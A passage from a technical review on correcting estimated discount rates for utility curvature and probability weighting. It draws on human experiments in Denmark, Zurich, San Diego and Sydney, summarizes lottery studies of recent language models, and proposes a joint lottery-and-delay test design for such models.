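In the 2008 experiment, a representative sample of 253 Danish adults chose between 3,000 kroner in one month and a larger sum up to 24 months after that, at yearly interest rates of up to 50%. Each person had a 10% chance of being paid for one of their choices. The estimated discount rate was 25.2% under the assumption of linear utility, with a 95% interval of 22.8% to 27.6%. Including the lottery choices in the fit gave an r of 0.74 and a discount rate of 10.1%.

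The formula without background consumption would give a lower figure, since 1.252^0.26 − 1 is only about 6%. Andersen and colleagues set ω at 118 kroner, the average amount a Dane spent per day on nondurable goods in 2003. Take someone who is indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 3,756 in a year, which is 25.2% interest. Setting the two indexes equal gives

1 + d = [u(ω + 3756) − u(ω)] / [u(ω + 3000) − u(ω)]

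With r = 0.74 and ω = 0, the right-hand side is 1.06, a discount rate of 6%. With ω = 118, it is 1.101, a discount rate of 10.1%. This matches the published estimate more closely than one should expect, because the study fitted noisy choices at several delays, but the calculation shows that the missing four percentage points come from setting ω to 0.

The power function is steepest near zero. If the chooser starts from nothing, much of the value of either payment comes from its first few kroner, which both options provide. The extra 756 kroner adds proportionally little value, so a little impatience is enough to offset it. Someone who already has 118 kroner to spend is past the steepest part of the curve. For this person, the extra money adds proportionally more value, so it takes more impatience to explain the indifference.

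The estimated discount rate depends only slightly on ω, the background money figure taken from a household survey. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024) note in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* that raising ω from 50 to 200 kroner only lowers the 2008 estimate from 10.2% to 9.8%. If r stayed at 0.74, the same change would raise the rate in the example from about 9% to 11%. But ω is also in the lottery index, and a chooser with more background money needs a larger r to be equally cautious. The larger r lowers the discount rate, so the two effects almost cancel.

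The 6% figure is therefore slightly too low for the simple formula, because it uses an r estimated with background consumption in a formula that leaves it out. On the list in the table, someone with r = 0.74 and 118 kroner of background consumption is indifferent at a probability of about 0.69. Without background consumption, the same switching point implies an r of about 0.65, with which the simple formula gives 8%.

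The model adds a payment of 3,000 kroner to a single day's spending, though few people would spend it all on the day it arrived. Andersen and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the model spread the delayed payments over any number of days, and one day fitted the choices best. People apparently judged each payment almost in isolation. If they had added the payments to their savings, there would have been little curvature to correct.

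### Later estimates and differences between people

Andersen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2009 with the 413 Danes. The delays ran from two weeks to a year, the sooner payment was 1,500 or 3,000 kroner, and about half of the participants could have it immediately. The linear-utility rate was 18.3%, while the joint estimate was 8.9% (95% interval 7.4% to 10.4%), with an r of 0.65. With the study's ω of 130 kroner, the indifference equation above gives 8.7% for the larger payment and 9.5% for the smaller one instead of 18.3%. Cheung reports a larger correction in a replication by Susan Laury and colleagues with 103 American students, whose rate fell from 55.5% to 14.1%.

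The 2009 data showed almost no sign of hyperbolic discounting. A fitted hyperbola implied a rate of 9.25% at one day and 8.85% at one year. Correcting with a power function lowers the rates at all delays by nearly the same proportion, so the participants' uncorrected choices must already have been close to exponential.

Small changes in procedure had larger effects. Showing people the interest rate implied by each choice lowered the corrected discount rate by 3.6 percentage points, and presenting the delays from shortest to longest lowered it by 3.7. Both are large compared with a rate of 8.9%. Correcting for curvature doesn't remove these effects, and there is no reason to expect language models to be unaffected by them.

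Harrison and colleagues went back to 182 of the same people in 2010. Their model also allowed for probability weighting and for the possibility that more patient or less risk-averse people were more likely to take part. The mean discount rate was 10.9% in the first round and 7.5% in the second, while the medians were 4.4% and 4.1%, so a minority of very impatient people accounts for much of the average. They estimated r separately in each round because a change in curvature between rounds could otherwise be mistaken for a change in impatience. Researchers who compare a language model before and after training or steering face the same problem, so they need lottery choices from both versions.

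Curvature can also distort comparisons between individuals. Lopez-Guzman, Konova and colleagues (2018) wrote *Risk preferences impose a hidden distortion on measures of choice impulsivity* for psychologists and neuroscientists, who use discount rates to study addiction and mental illness but rarely measure risk preferences in the same people. Suppose two people both have a true discount rate of 11%, but the first has r = 0.4 and the second has r = 0.8. Without background consumption, their linear-utility rates would be 19% and 69%, so the second person would look more than three times as impulsive. Correcting both rates with the population's average r would still make the second person look more impulsive.

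### What lottery studies find about language models

Lottery studies suggest that the newest models are close to risk-neutral, with Anthropic's recent models as the main exception. The most detailed evidence comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They had models choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a lottery with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They repeated the choice 50 times for each of the 11 sure amounts and estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model is indifferent between the two options.

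GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues describe as perfect risk neutrality. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model that takes the sure option in a tie will gamble when the sure option is 9 tokens and decline when it is 10, so its estimated switch point is about 9.5. If curvature is the only source of risk aversion, GPT-4.1's figure corresponds to an r of about 0.29, and GPT-5.1's to 0.10 at most.

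The trend was less regular in smaller models. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking, and GPT-5.4 nano was more risk-averse than GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the trend to newer models calculating expected values and choosing the larger one.

Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models and much less consistent. Reversing the order of the options moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.46 tokens. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. A drop of 1.46 tokens from 9.5 would raise the implied r from 0.07 to 0.24, so the layout of the questions could noticeably change a corrected discount rate for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

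Earlier work got different results, partly because it asked models to imitate people. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini answer lottery surveys as if they were the respondents in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing, given each person's age, gender, education, income and city. Both models were more risk-averse than the real respondents, GPT-4o more so than o1-mini, and both were further from the human answers when the prompt was in Chinese.

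These results show how cautious the models expect people to be, which may differ from how they choose as themselves. The English prompt also told them to "carefully consider and compare the expected income with the potential risks", which could make anyone more cautious. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's original prizes, which probably appear in the models' training data along with the usual human answers. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, also assigned personas and found that models chose sensibly for them in simple situations but did worse in more complex economic decisions.

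Some models' choices may not fit any utility function well enough for r to mean much. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated random pairs of lotteries for six small open models and fitted a wide range of utility functions, using the same kind of noise term as above. On choices left out of the fit, the best function predicted 94% correctly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% for a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason, which is not much better than guessing. The power function was best for two Qwen models, with 75% and 83% accuracy. They also found that the best-fitting function was often not concave, and they warn against interpreting a fitted curve before checking that it predicts the model's choices.

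For the newer GPT models, a correction based on these lotteries would be small. If GPT-5 had GPT-5.1's maximum r of 0.10, its discount rate in *EconEvals* would fall from 4.9% to 4.4%. Correction lowers the human discount rate more. The Danes of 2008 look about five times as impatient as GPT-5 if utility is linear for both, but only about twice as impatient after correction. This comparison is rough because the discount rate and r come from different models and different prompts, one about tokens and the other about a user's dollars.

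None of these lottery studies or the earlier studies of delayed money gave the same model both lists and fitted them jointly. Ross and colleagues came closest, but used their curved utility function only for the gambles.

### A joint test for language models

The Danish design needs only a few changes. The researcher would give one model 40 lottery questions and 40 delay questions, each in a fresh conversation with the same reasoning settings. All the questions would concern dollars that a named user will receive, and the delay questions would state that both payments are certain to arrive on the promised date. A typical delay question might offer the user $200 today or $210 in 12 months and ask the model for a one-letter answer.

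The money should belong to the same person in both lists, because a model could be cautious with a user's savings and indifferent to its own tokens. The user's money is the better choice for the main test, since models do advise people about money. The researcher could then repeat both lists with tokens for the model itself, which would require a separate estimate of r.

Two sets of prizes between about $5 and $450 would cover the sums in the delay list. The amounts should differ somewhat from Holt and Laury's, so that a model is less likely to recognize the experiment. Probability steps of 0.1 are too coarse for recent models, because any risk-aversion coefficient r between −0.14 and 0.15 gives the same switching row. If the linear-utility rate is 10%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 8% to 11.5%. Each set should therefore have the usual ten rows, plus ten more in steps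 of 0.02 around the probability at which the two lotteries have the same average payoff.

In the delay rows, the model chooses between $200 sooner and a larger payment 1, 6, 12 or 24 months later. At each delay, ten rows offer yearly interest rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The largest later payment is $450, the same as the largest lottery prize. A second run could push both payments back by 30 days to check whether the model is especially drawn to money today.

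Collecting 50 answers per row, as Mikaelson and colleagues did, would give 4,000 answers per model. It would be better to spread each row's answers over five wordings and both orders of the options than to repeat one prompt 50 times. The confidence intervals should come from resampling whole wordings, since repeated answers to the same prompt are not like answers from 50 different people. Refusals need a separate category, because counting them as safe choices would inflate r.

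More samples won't narrow the estimate of r for a model that always gives the same answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent, for example, varied by only 0.002 tokens between runs. With such a model, every r between the values implied by the two rows where it switches fits equally well, and the estimated noise term shrinks toward zero. The researcher should report that range of r or add finer rows.

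**Background consumption.** A language model has no daily spending, so there is no survey figure to use. One option is to tell the model in both lists that the user spends about $26 a day, roughly the Danish figure in 2009, and to use that as ω. Repeating the lists without that sentence would show whether it affects the choices. For a nearly risk-neutral model, the value of ω hardly matters. If $210 in a year matches $200 now and r = 0.1, the discount rate is 4.5% with ω = 0 and 4.6% with ω = $26. With r = 0.74, the rates are 1.3% and 2.6%, so for a strongly risk-averse model the researcher should report the rate for several values of ω.

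Before fitting real answers, it would be worth simulating a chooser with a known r and d to confirm that the procedure recovers them. After fitting, the researcher should check predictions on held-out rows from both lists and publish the linear-utility rate next to the corrected one, so readers can see how much the correction changed the rate.

### If curvature under risk does not carry over to time

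The correction assumes that the same utility function u applies to both lists. If the curvature for delayed money is s, rather than the r estimated from the lotteries, then without background consumption the true discount rate is m(1)^(1−s) − 1, but joint estimation calculates m(1)^(1−r) − 1. If the Danish participants in the 2008 study had r = 0.74 for gambles but valued delayed money linearly (s = 0), their true rate would be the original 25%, and the correction to 10% would have made the estimate wrong.

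Some evidence contradicts the standard model that links the two. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues tested it with lotteries over payments on two dates. For example, one coin flip might give either a large sum on both dates or a small sum on both, while another gives a large sum on one date and a small sum on the other, with the coin deciding which comes first. Each date has the same even chance of a large sum under both flips, so a chooser who simply adds up discounted utilities should be indifferent between them. The participants tended to prefer the second kind of gamble, which balances a bad date with a good one, and Andersen and colleagues conclude that the additive model does not represent the participants' preferences well.

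For language models, the more obvious danger is the opposite of the one in the Danish example. A model that chooses between lotteries by calculating expected values will appear to have r = 0, however it values delayed money. Suppose it also treats $110 in a year as equivalent to $100 now. Joint estimation would leave its discount rate at 10%. If the model's choices over time reflected a curvature of s = 0.5, the true rate would be 4.9%. The error would not show up as a poor fit, because r = 0 would fit the lottery choices perfectly and a 10% discount rate would fit the delay choices as well as the true combination.

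## Probability weighting and doubt about delayed payments

Joint estimation attributes all of a chooser's caution about lotteries to the curvature of utility. If some of that caution comes from distorting the stated probabilities, the method overcorrects the discount rate. Probabilities can also affect the delay questions, because a chooser who doubts a promise to pay later is facing a gamble.

### Weighting that looks like curvature

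Rank-dependent utility keeps the utility function u and adds a weighting function w for probabilities. It values a lottery that pays x1 with probability p, and a smaller sum x2 otherwise, as

w(p)u(x1) + (1 − w(p))u(x2)

Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p. Researchers mostly use one of two weighting functions. The first comes from Drazen Prelec, and the second from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman:

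w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

w(p) = p^γ/(p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Each weighting function is a straight line when its parameters equal 1. When α or γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get more weight than their stated values and large ones get less. Raising β lowers the whole Prelec curve.

The examples below use α = 0.5 and β = 1, close to the average estimates for students in Zurich in *Viewing the future through a warped lens* (Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin, 2011). With these values, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.18, a 50% chance 0.43 and a 95% chance 0.80.

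Suppose a chooser with these weights has linear utility and is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year. Its discount rate is 50% and needs no correction. It values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $43.50, because it multiplies $100 by 0.435. A researcher who assumes expected utility will solve 0.5 × 100^(1−r) = 43.5^(1−r) for r and get 0.17. The researcher will then wrongly correct the discount rate to 1.5^0.83 − 1, or 40%.

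The size of the error depends on which gamble the researcher uses. The chooser is the same in every row, with linear utility and a true rate of 50%.

| Chance of winning $100 | Sure sum of equal value | r if the researcher assumes expected utility | "Corrected" discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | −0.52 | 85% |
| 25% | $31 | −0.18 | 61% |
| 50% | $43 | 0.17 | 40% |
| 75% | $58 | 0.46 | 24% |
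| 90% | $72 | 0.68 | 14% |
| 95% | $80 | 0.77 | 10% |

Gambles with a high chance of winning make the chooser look risk-averse and more patient than it is, while gambles with a low chance make it look risk-seeking and less patient than it is. On the Danish lottery list from the previous section, this chooser would be indifferent at a probability of about 0.52, which implies an r of 0.21 and a discount rate of 38%. Probability weighting of this strength would therefore not be enough to explain the Danes' r of 0.74.

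The best lottery data on recent language models have this weakness. Mikaelson and colleagues used only 50–50 lotteries, so GPT-4.1's r of 0.29 is correct only if utility curvature alone explains its caution. Linear utility with w(0.5) = 0.38 fits equally well, and if that is the right model, GPT-4.1's discount rate shouldn't be corrected.

### When the later payment might not arrive

Suppose a chooser believes that a promise to pay has a probability s of surviving each year. A payment due in t years then arrives with probability s^t, and under expected utility the indifference equation becomes

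u(x) = s^t D(t)u(y)

If a chooser has a constant annual discount rate d and believes a promised payment has probability s of surviving each year, it behaves as if its discount rate were (1 + d)/s − 1. A perfectly patient chooser (d = 0) that expects one promise in ten to fail each year therefore appears to have a discount rate of about 11%. A constant chance of default raises the apparent rate equally at every delay, so it doesn't make discounting look hyperbolic.

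Probability weighting changes this because the weight on a delayed payment becomes w(s^t)D(t), and the Prelec function is very steep near certainty. The table shows a chooser with no impatience, linear utility, the same weights as before and s = 0.9. Rates assume continuous compounding.

| Delay | Chance that the payment arrives | Weight on that chance | Later sum that matches $100 now | Apparent yearly rate |
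|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.1% | 0.91 | $110 | 112% |
| 1 year | 90% | 0.72 | $138 | 32% |
| 10 years | 35% | 0.36 | $279 | 10% |

Without the distortion, the rate would be 10.5% in every row. With it, a default risk of less than 1% lowers the value of a payment due in a month by 9%, and the apparent rate falls steeply as the delay grows. Thaler's respondents showed the same kind of decline.

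The economist Yoram Halevy made this argument in 2008. Only the present is certain, so people who put extra weight on certainty will favour the present even if their underlying discount rate is constant. In Halevy's example, promises have a 1% chance of failing each week. The first choice is between $100 now and $110 in four weeks, and the second is between $100 in 26 weeks and $110 in 30 weeks. With the Prelec weights above, a chooser with no impatience values the $110 in four weeks at only $90, so it takes the $100 now. In the second choice, it values the $110 at about $64 and the $100 at about $60, so its preference reverses and it waits for the $110.

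Halevy's evidence was Keren and Roelofsma's experiment with Dutch florins, which also included choices between 26 and 30 weeks. When payment was certain, 82% of people chose the earlier sum if it was immediate, but only 37% did if it was 26 weeks away. That gap of 45 percentage points shrank to 29 when both payments had a 90% chance of arriving, and to 6 when they had a 50% chance. If people were simply more impatient about the present, the gap should not have depended on the odds. (Later experiments, in which people divided a budget between two risky dates, have produced evidence against this explanation.)

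Theorists have disagreed about whether the converse holds, that a falling discount rate implies distorted probabilities. Halevy linked extra impatience about the present to the common ratio effect, in which people reverse their choice between two gambles when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. Saito, in *Strotz Meets Allais*, showed that this equivalence fails in one direction and proposed the certainty effect, an extra preference for sure outcomes, as the correct counterpart. A reply with the same title, *Strotz meets Allais*, showed that extra impatience about the present doesn't necessarily imply the certainty effect either, unless the pattern holds whatever scale is used to measure time. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019) worked out the full two-way conditions in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*. A falling discount rate alone therefore can't establish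 that a language model overweights certainty, so testing for this also requires lottery questions.

### The Zurich experiment

Epper and colleagues tested whether people who distort probabilities more also have discount rates that fall more with delay. They analyzed the choices of 112 students in Zurich. Each student valued 20 lotteries against lists of sure amounts. The chance of the higher prize ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lower prize was above zero in most of the lotteries. The students then chose between 60 Swiss francs the next day and a larger sum two or four months later, at yearly interest rates of up to 95%.

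The experimenters took unusual care to make the delayed payments credible. Every student was paid for one delay choice, and an official university voucher backed the payment. Payments due the next day also required a trip to the cash desk, so waiting longer took no extra effort.

Among the 89 students whose discount rates fell within the range of the questions, the average rate was 37% over two months and 30% over four. The rate fell with delay for 54% of them, stayed constant for 29% and rose for 17%. The average α was 0.43 among students whose rate fell, 0.57 among those whose rate stayed constant and 0.63 among those whose rate rose. In a regression, each 0.1 decrease in α was associated with a fall in the discount rate that was about 2 percentage points larger. Curvature, gender, age, income and performance on a short reasoning test had no significant effect on the fall.

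Once the model allowed for probability weighting, the students' utility was nearly linear, with an average r of 0.13. The students differ from the Danes in too many ways to compare the two groups directly, but the low average is a reason to think that estimates of r that leave out weighting may be too high.

Epper and colleagues attribute the link to doubt about the future. They calculate that if the students saw a 1% yearly chance of default and distorted it by their average probability weights, their choices would be consistent with a pure discount rate of about 8.5%. The students' apparent rates of 30% or more would then come mostly from this small doubt. This is only a possible reading of the data, because nobody asked the students how likely they thought payment was. Epper and colleagues also accept that some unmeasured trait could cause both patterns.

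### An unknown chance of default

The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that discounting can be hyperbolic with no distortion of probabilities at all. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post, works through the argument. If promises fail at a constant rate λ per year, one due in t years survives with probability e^(−λt). Sozou's chooser doesn't know λ and believes that low values are more likely than high ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average value of λ is then k. To find the chance that the promise survives, multiply e^(−λt) by this density and add up over all values of λ:

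∫ (1/k)e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. With k = 0.5, a perfectly patient chooser would want $150 in a year, or $600 in ten years, to give up $100 now. The chooser's apparent discount rate falls with delay because a promise that has gone unbroken for several years is probably one of the safer ones.

Sozou's chooser and Halevy's would respond differently to being told the default risk. If a prompt stated a fixed risk of 1% a month, Sozou's chooser would no longer be uncertain about the risk, so it would discount exponentially. Halevy's would still overweight certainty, so its apparent discount rate would still fall steeply with delay.

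### Probability weights in language models

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether fitted probability weights stay the same when words replace numbers. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed to describe human choices, combines curved utility and probability weighting with a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. Wang and colleagues gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier experiment in Vietnam and asked each question 256 times. They told the models not to reason, or not to calculate expected values, and fitted the Tversky-Kahneman function to the answers.

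With numerical probabilities, γ ranged from 0.58 for Mistral-7B to 3.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was 2.89 for GPT-5 Mini, 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.69 for people. An even chance gets a weight of 0.40 when γ is 0.58 and 0.13 when γ is 3.65. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed the study's minimum standards of fit, so their parameters mean little.

Wang and colleagues then found the numerical probability each model treated as equivalent to each phrase, such as "highly likely", and rewrote the lotteries with phrases in place of numbers. With phrases in both options, γ rose from 0.58 to 1.33 for Mistral-7B and fell from 0.87 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5-32B. The 95% intervals were far too narrow for sampling error to explain these shifts.

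Poor matching might explain some of them. For Qwen2.5-32B, 10% was replaced with "somewhat likely", a phrase the model had treated as equivalent to about 46%. The fitted formula also has no separate noise term, so the curvature parameter reflects both how consistently a model chooses and how it values money. It is therefore risky to correct a discount rate using the study's curvature estimates (equivalent to an r of 0.40 to 0.57).

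Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that estimates of a model's utility curvature and probability weighting also depend on how the model learns the odds. They tested 20 models on variations of three pairs of gambles, either stating the probabilities or listing 20 or 100 past outcomes. GPT-5.1's curvature exponent (1 − r) rose from 0.87 with stated probabilities to 1.01 with past outcomes, and its weighting parameter rose from 0.81 to 0.99. GPT-4.1's weighting parameter fell from 2.17 to 0.74.

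The reasoning models in this study mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, but their fitted parameters varied widely. With stated probabilities, two "Think" versions of the open Olmo 3 model had an exponent of 1.33, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.1, and the formula fitted all three almost perfectly. Using these exponents to correct a 50% discount rate would give 71% for the Olmo models and 42% for GPT-5.1. Three pairs of gambles are probably too few to determine the parameters of a model that nearly always maximizes expected value. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the fitted values as precise. When they fitted a different version of prospect theory to their human participants, the exponent dropped from 0.87 to 0.04, even though both versions fitted about equally well.

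Other studies suggest that distortion is often small when a model sees numerical odds and can reason before answering. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted the Prelec function to Qwen3-4B and found that both its weighting and its utility were close to linear when it reasoned first. Ross and colleagues found no distortion for gains in GPT-4 Turbo, but more distortion than in people for losses, so a result for gains may not apply to questions about delayed debts. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory fitted eight of nine models best, although their choices largely followed expected value. This was partly because the models preferred the sure option when expected values were equal, which could result from either slightly concave utility or a small overweighting of certainty.

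Even a nearly linear weighting function can change with the prompt. Tak and colleagues found that when a prompt told Qwen3-4B to feel fear, the model almost never gambled, and the fitted function gave even high probabilities a low weight. Even with neutral wording, the model strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one. This preference matters for delay questions because a prompt that doesn't mention default risk leaves the chance of payment unknown.

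The fitted weights are therefore too unstable for researchers to use weights from one study to correct a discount rate from another. For a reasoning model given numerical odds, w(p) = p is a sensible starting assumption, but researchers need to check it with the same model and the same style of prompt as the delay questions.

### Separating weighting, curvature and doubt

Checking for probability weighting requires lotteries at several probabilities. Most rows in the lists proposed in the previous section are near even odds, so a researcher should add gambles with a 5%, 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% and 95% chance of winning. If expected utility with a power function is right, the same r will fit all of them. If the apparent r rises with the chance of winning, as in the first table above, the AI model is distorting probabilities.

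Varying the probability is not enough if every gamble pays a prize G or nothing. Let C be the sure sum that the model values equally. Combining the Prelec function with power utility gives

ln(−ln(C/G)) = ln(β/(1 − r)) + α ln(−ln p)

The slope gives α, but β and r appear only in the ratio β/(1 − r), so these gambles cannot separate them. Tak and colleagues, who used gambles of this form, report that fear changed both weighting and curvature, but the sums at which the model was indifferent don't determine how much of the change came from each.

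Raising the lower prize above zero solves the problem. The chooser who has linear utility and gives an even chance a weight of 0.435 values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $43.50, as does one who weights probabilities correctly and has r = 0.17. But the first values an even chance of $100 or $50 at about $71.70, and the second values it at about $74.30. The difference is small, so the sure amounts need to rise in steps of a dollar or less. *Theory as data compression* (2026) makes the more general point that an unbalanced set of lotteries can favour one theory of risk over another when researchers compare how well they fit.

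To remove doubt, researchers should state in the prompt that payment is guaranteed and explain why, for example that a bank already holds both sums and will release each on its date. They should also ask the same questions without that statement. Suppose $100 now is worth as much to a model as $150 in a year without the guarantee, or $120 in a year with it. Doubt then accounts for 1 − ln 1.2/ln 1.5, or 55%, of the discount rate under continuous compounding. This share is the same for any r, because curvature multiplies both logarithms by the same factor. The implied probability of payment without the guarantee depends on r. Assuming no probability weighting, it is 80% if utility is linear and 94% if r = 0.74.

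A model might also choose the later payment more often because the prompt draws attention to it. The guarantee should therefore cover both payments, and a control version could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one giving the bank's address. Another version could give both payments a 90% chance of arriving, as Keren and Roelofsma did. A model that follows expected utility and believes the guarantee would make the same choices as when both payments are certain. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would be a good first subject, since one of its explanations in *EconEvals* mentioned the risk of non-payment, and its discount rate fell steeply with delay.

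## Measuring curvature from choices over time

Joint estimation assumes that curvature measured with gambles also applies to delayed money. Researchers can test that assumption, or do without it, by measuring curvature from choices that involve delay but no risk. Ordinary price lists can't do this because each option pays on a single date. If options can split the money between two dates, choices among them can show how strongly the chooser prefers spreading the money out over receiving most of it on one date.

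### How a divided budget reveals curvature

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, introduced the convex time budget, in which the chooser divides a sum between an earlier and a later date at a stated exchange rate. Suppose a chooser has $100 and can take any part of it now. Each dollar left over becomes R dollars after k years. If c1 is the payment now and c2 is the later payment, the budget is

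R·c1 + c2 = 100R

An ordinary delay question offers only the two ends of this line, $100 now or 100R dollars later. The convex budget also allows every mixture of the two.

The chooser wants to make u(c1) + D(k)u(c2) as large as possible. Leaving one more dollar for later costs u′(c1), the utility of the last dollar taken now, and it gains R·D(k)·u′(c2). At the best division the cost equals the gain:

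u′(c1) = R·D(k)·u′(c2)

For the power function, u′(c) = c^(−r), so (c2/c1)^r = R·D(k). With exponential discounting, taking logarithms gives

ln(c2/c1) = (1/r)·ln R − (ln(1 + d)/r)·k

The response to the exchange rate identifies curvature, because the coefficient on ln R is 1/r. A chooser with strongly concave utility wants similar amounts on both dates and hardly reacts when waiting becomes more profitable, while one with nearly linear utility moves almost everything to whichever date offers the better deal. The response to the delay k identifies the discount rate, because dividing the coefficient on k by the coefficient on ln R gives −ln(1 + d). By the same formula, a chooser with concave utility takes equal amounts on both dates exactly when R = (1 + d)^k, whatever its r.

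The two choosers from the first section agree about every pair of single payments, but they give very different answers when each divides $100 between now and a year from now.

| Dollars in a year per dollar given up now | Linear utility, 50% discount rate | r = 0.74, 11% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $100 now, nothing later | $54 now, $46 later |
| 1.40 | $100 now, nothing later | $51 now, $69 later |
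| 1.60 | Nothing now, $160 later | $49 now, $81 later |
| 2.00 | Nothing now, $200 later | $47 now, $105 later |

Two rows are enough to recover the second chooser's preferences. When R doubles from 1 to 2, the ratio c2/c1 rises by a factor of 2.55. The coefficient 1/r is therefore ln 2.55/ln 2, or 1.35, which gives r = 0.74. With r known, the $54 and $46 in the first row give the 11% discount rate.

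### Near-linear utility and all-or-nothing answers

Andreoni and Sprenger gave 97 students in San Diego 45 such budgets of 100 tokens each. The sooner payment came on the day of the experiment or one or five weeks later, and the later payment came 5, 10 or 14 weeks after that. A token was usually worth 20 cents on the later date and between 10 and 20 cents on the sooner one, so yearly interest rates ran from zero to about 1,300%. To make the dates differ only in timing, they sent both payments as cheques to the students' campus mailboxes, paid every student at least $5 on each date, and gave each a professor's business card in case a cheque went missing. In a survey, 97% of the students said they trusted that the money would come.

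The main estimates were a yearly discount rate of 30% and an r of 0.08, with no special preference for money available the same day. Counting the students' ordinary spending of about $7 a day as background consumption raised r to 0.13 or 0.29, depending on the statistical method, and lowered the discount rate to 25–28%. All these values of r are far below the 0.74 that Andersen and colleagues found with gambles in Denmark.

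The low r reflects how rarely the students divided their tokens. Cheung's survey reports that 52.4% of allocations put everything on the later date and 17.1% put everything on the sooner one. More than a third of the students never split a budget. If waiting ten weeks pays 25%, someone with r = 0.74 and a 10% discount rate would put about 49 of the 100 tokens on the sooner date, while someone with r = 0.08 and a 30% rate would put about 13 there.

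These all-or-nothing answers cause two statistical problems. The formula needs the ratio c2/c1, which is zero or undefined when one payment is zero. An extreme answer also gives only a limit on the chooser's preference, since they might have wanted to go further than the budget allowed. Some of Andreoni and Sprenger's estimates account for this limit, but their main one finds the curve that comes closest to the average allocation.

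Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau and Elisabet Rutström objected to that method in 2013 because hardly anyone chose an allocation near the average. If seven people in ten leave all their tokens for later and three take them all now, the average is to take 30% of the tokens now. A curve fitted to that average implies a person with concave utility who splits the budget 30 to 70, but none of the ten did that. Harrison, Lau and Rutström instead used the same data to model the probability of each possible allocation. According to Cheung's survey, this gave an r of −0.36, which means convex utility.

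The dispute affects whether correcting for curvature lowers or raises the discount rate. If a linear-utility calculation gives a rate of 50%, an r of 0.08 lowers it to 45%, while an r of −0.36 raises it to 74%. Some of the disagreement comes from treating a varied group as one person. When Andreoni and Sprenger fitted each student separately, estimated utility was almost exactly linear for students who never split a budget and more curved for those who split more often.

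Testing one language model at a time removes the differences between people, but the same problem can return when a researcher samples the model repeatedly. A model that answers "all now" in 15 runs and "all later" in 35 has the same average as one that always takes 30 of 100 tokens now. The first pattern suggests noise around a switching point, and only the second suggests concave utility. The researcher should therefore check the spread of answers before fitting anything.

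If a model gives only extreme answers, they rule out concave utility, at least when there is no background consumption, but fit linear and convex utility equally well. The discount rate calculated by assuming linear utility is then the lowest rate consistent with the answers.

### Two-date payments in a price list

Dividing 100 tokens is harder than choosing between two options, and some people may simplify the task by putting everything on one date. Cheung (2019), in *Eliciting Utility Curvature in Time Preference*, avoided this by turning Holt and Laury's list of gambles into choices over time. In the first row, option A pays $17 in one week and $20 in 28 weeks, while option B pays $1 in one week and $38 in 28 weeks, in Australian dollars. Choosing B means giving up $16 in the first payment to get $18 more in the second. The second date moves three weeks closer with each row, so the yearly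 return from choosing B rises.

Other lists compare A with an option that pays nearly everything in the first week, so A becomes the patient choice, at the same rate of return. A chooser with linear utility would switch in the same row in every list. One with concave utility tends to prefer the balanced option A in both kinds of list, so it looks impatient in the first and patient in the second. The distance between the two switching rows measures curvature, and their overall position measures impatience.

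The 122 students in Sydney leaned toward A, but only by half a row per list of ten. In the matching gamble list, they made 2.1 more safe choices than a risk-neutral person would. The estimates of r were 0.02 over time and 0.55 under risk. Correcting for the curvature found over time lowered their discount rate only from 63.9% to 62.6%.

The two kinds of curvature were also uncorrelated across individuals, so students who were more cautious with gambles were no more likely to prefer balanced payments. Andreoni and Sprenger had found the same in San Diego, where students' answers to gambles did not predict the curvature in their budgets. In Sydney, estimates based on choices over time reproduced an average of 89% of each student's delay choices. Estimates that took curvature from gambles reproduced 68%, because they predicted a much stronger preference for option A. With r = 0.74 and an 11%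 discount rate, a person would take A in every row of both lists in which the two dates differ.

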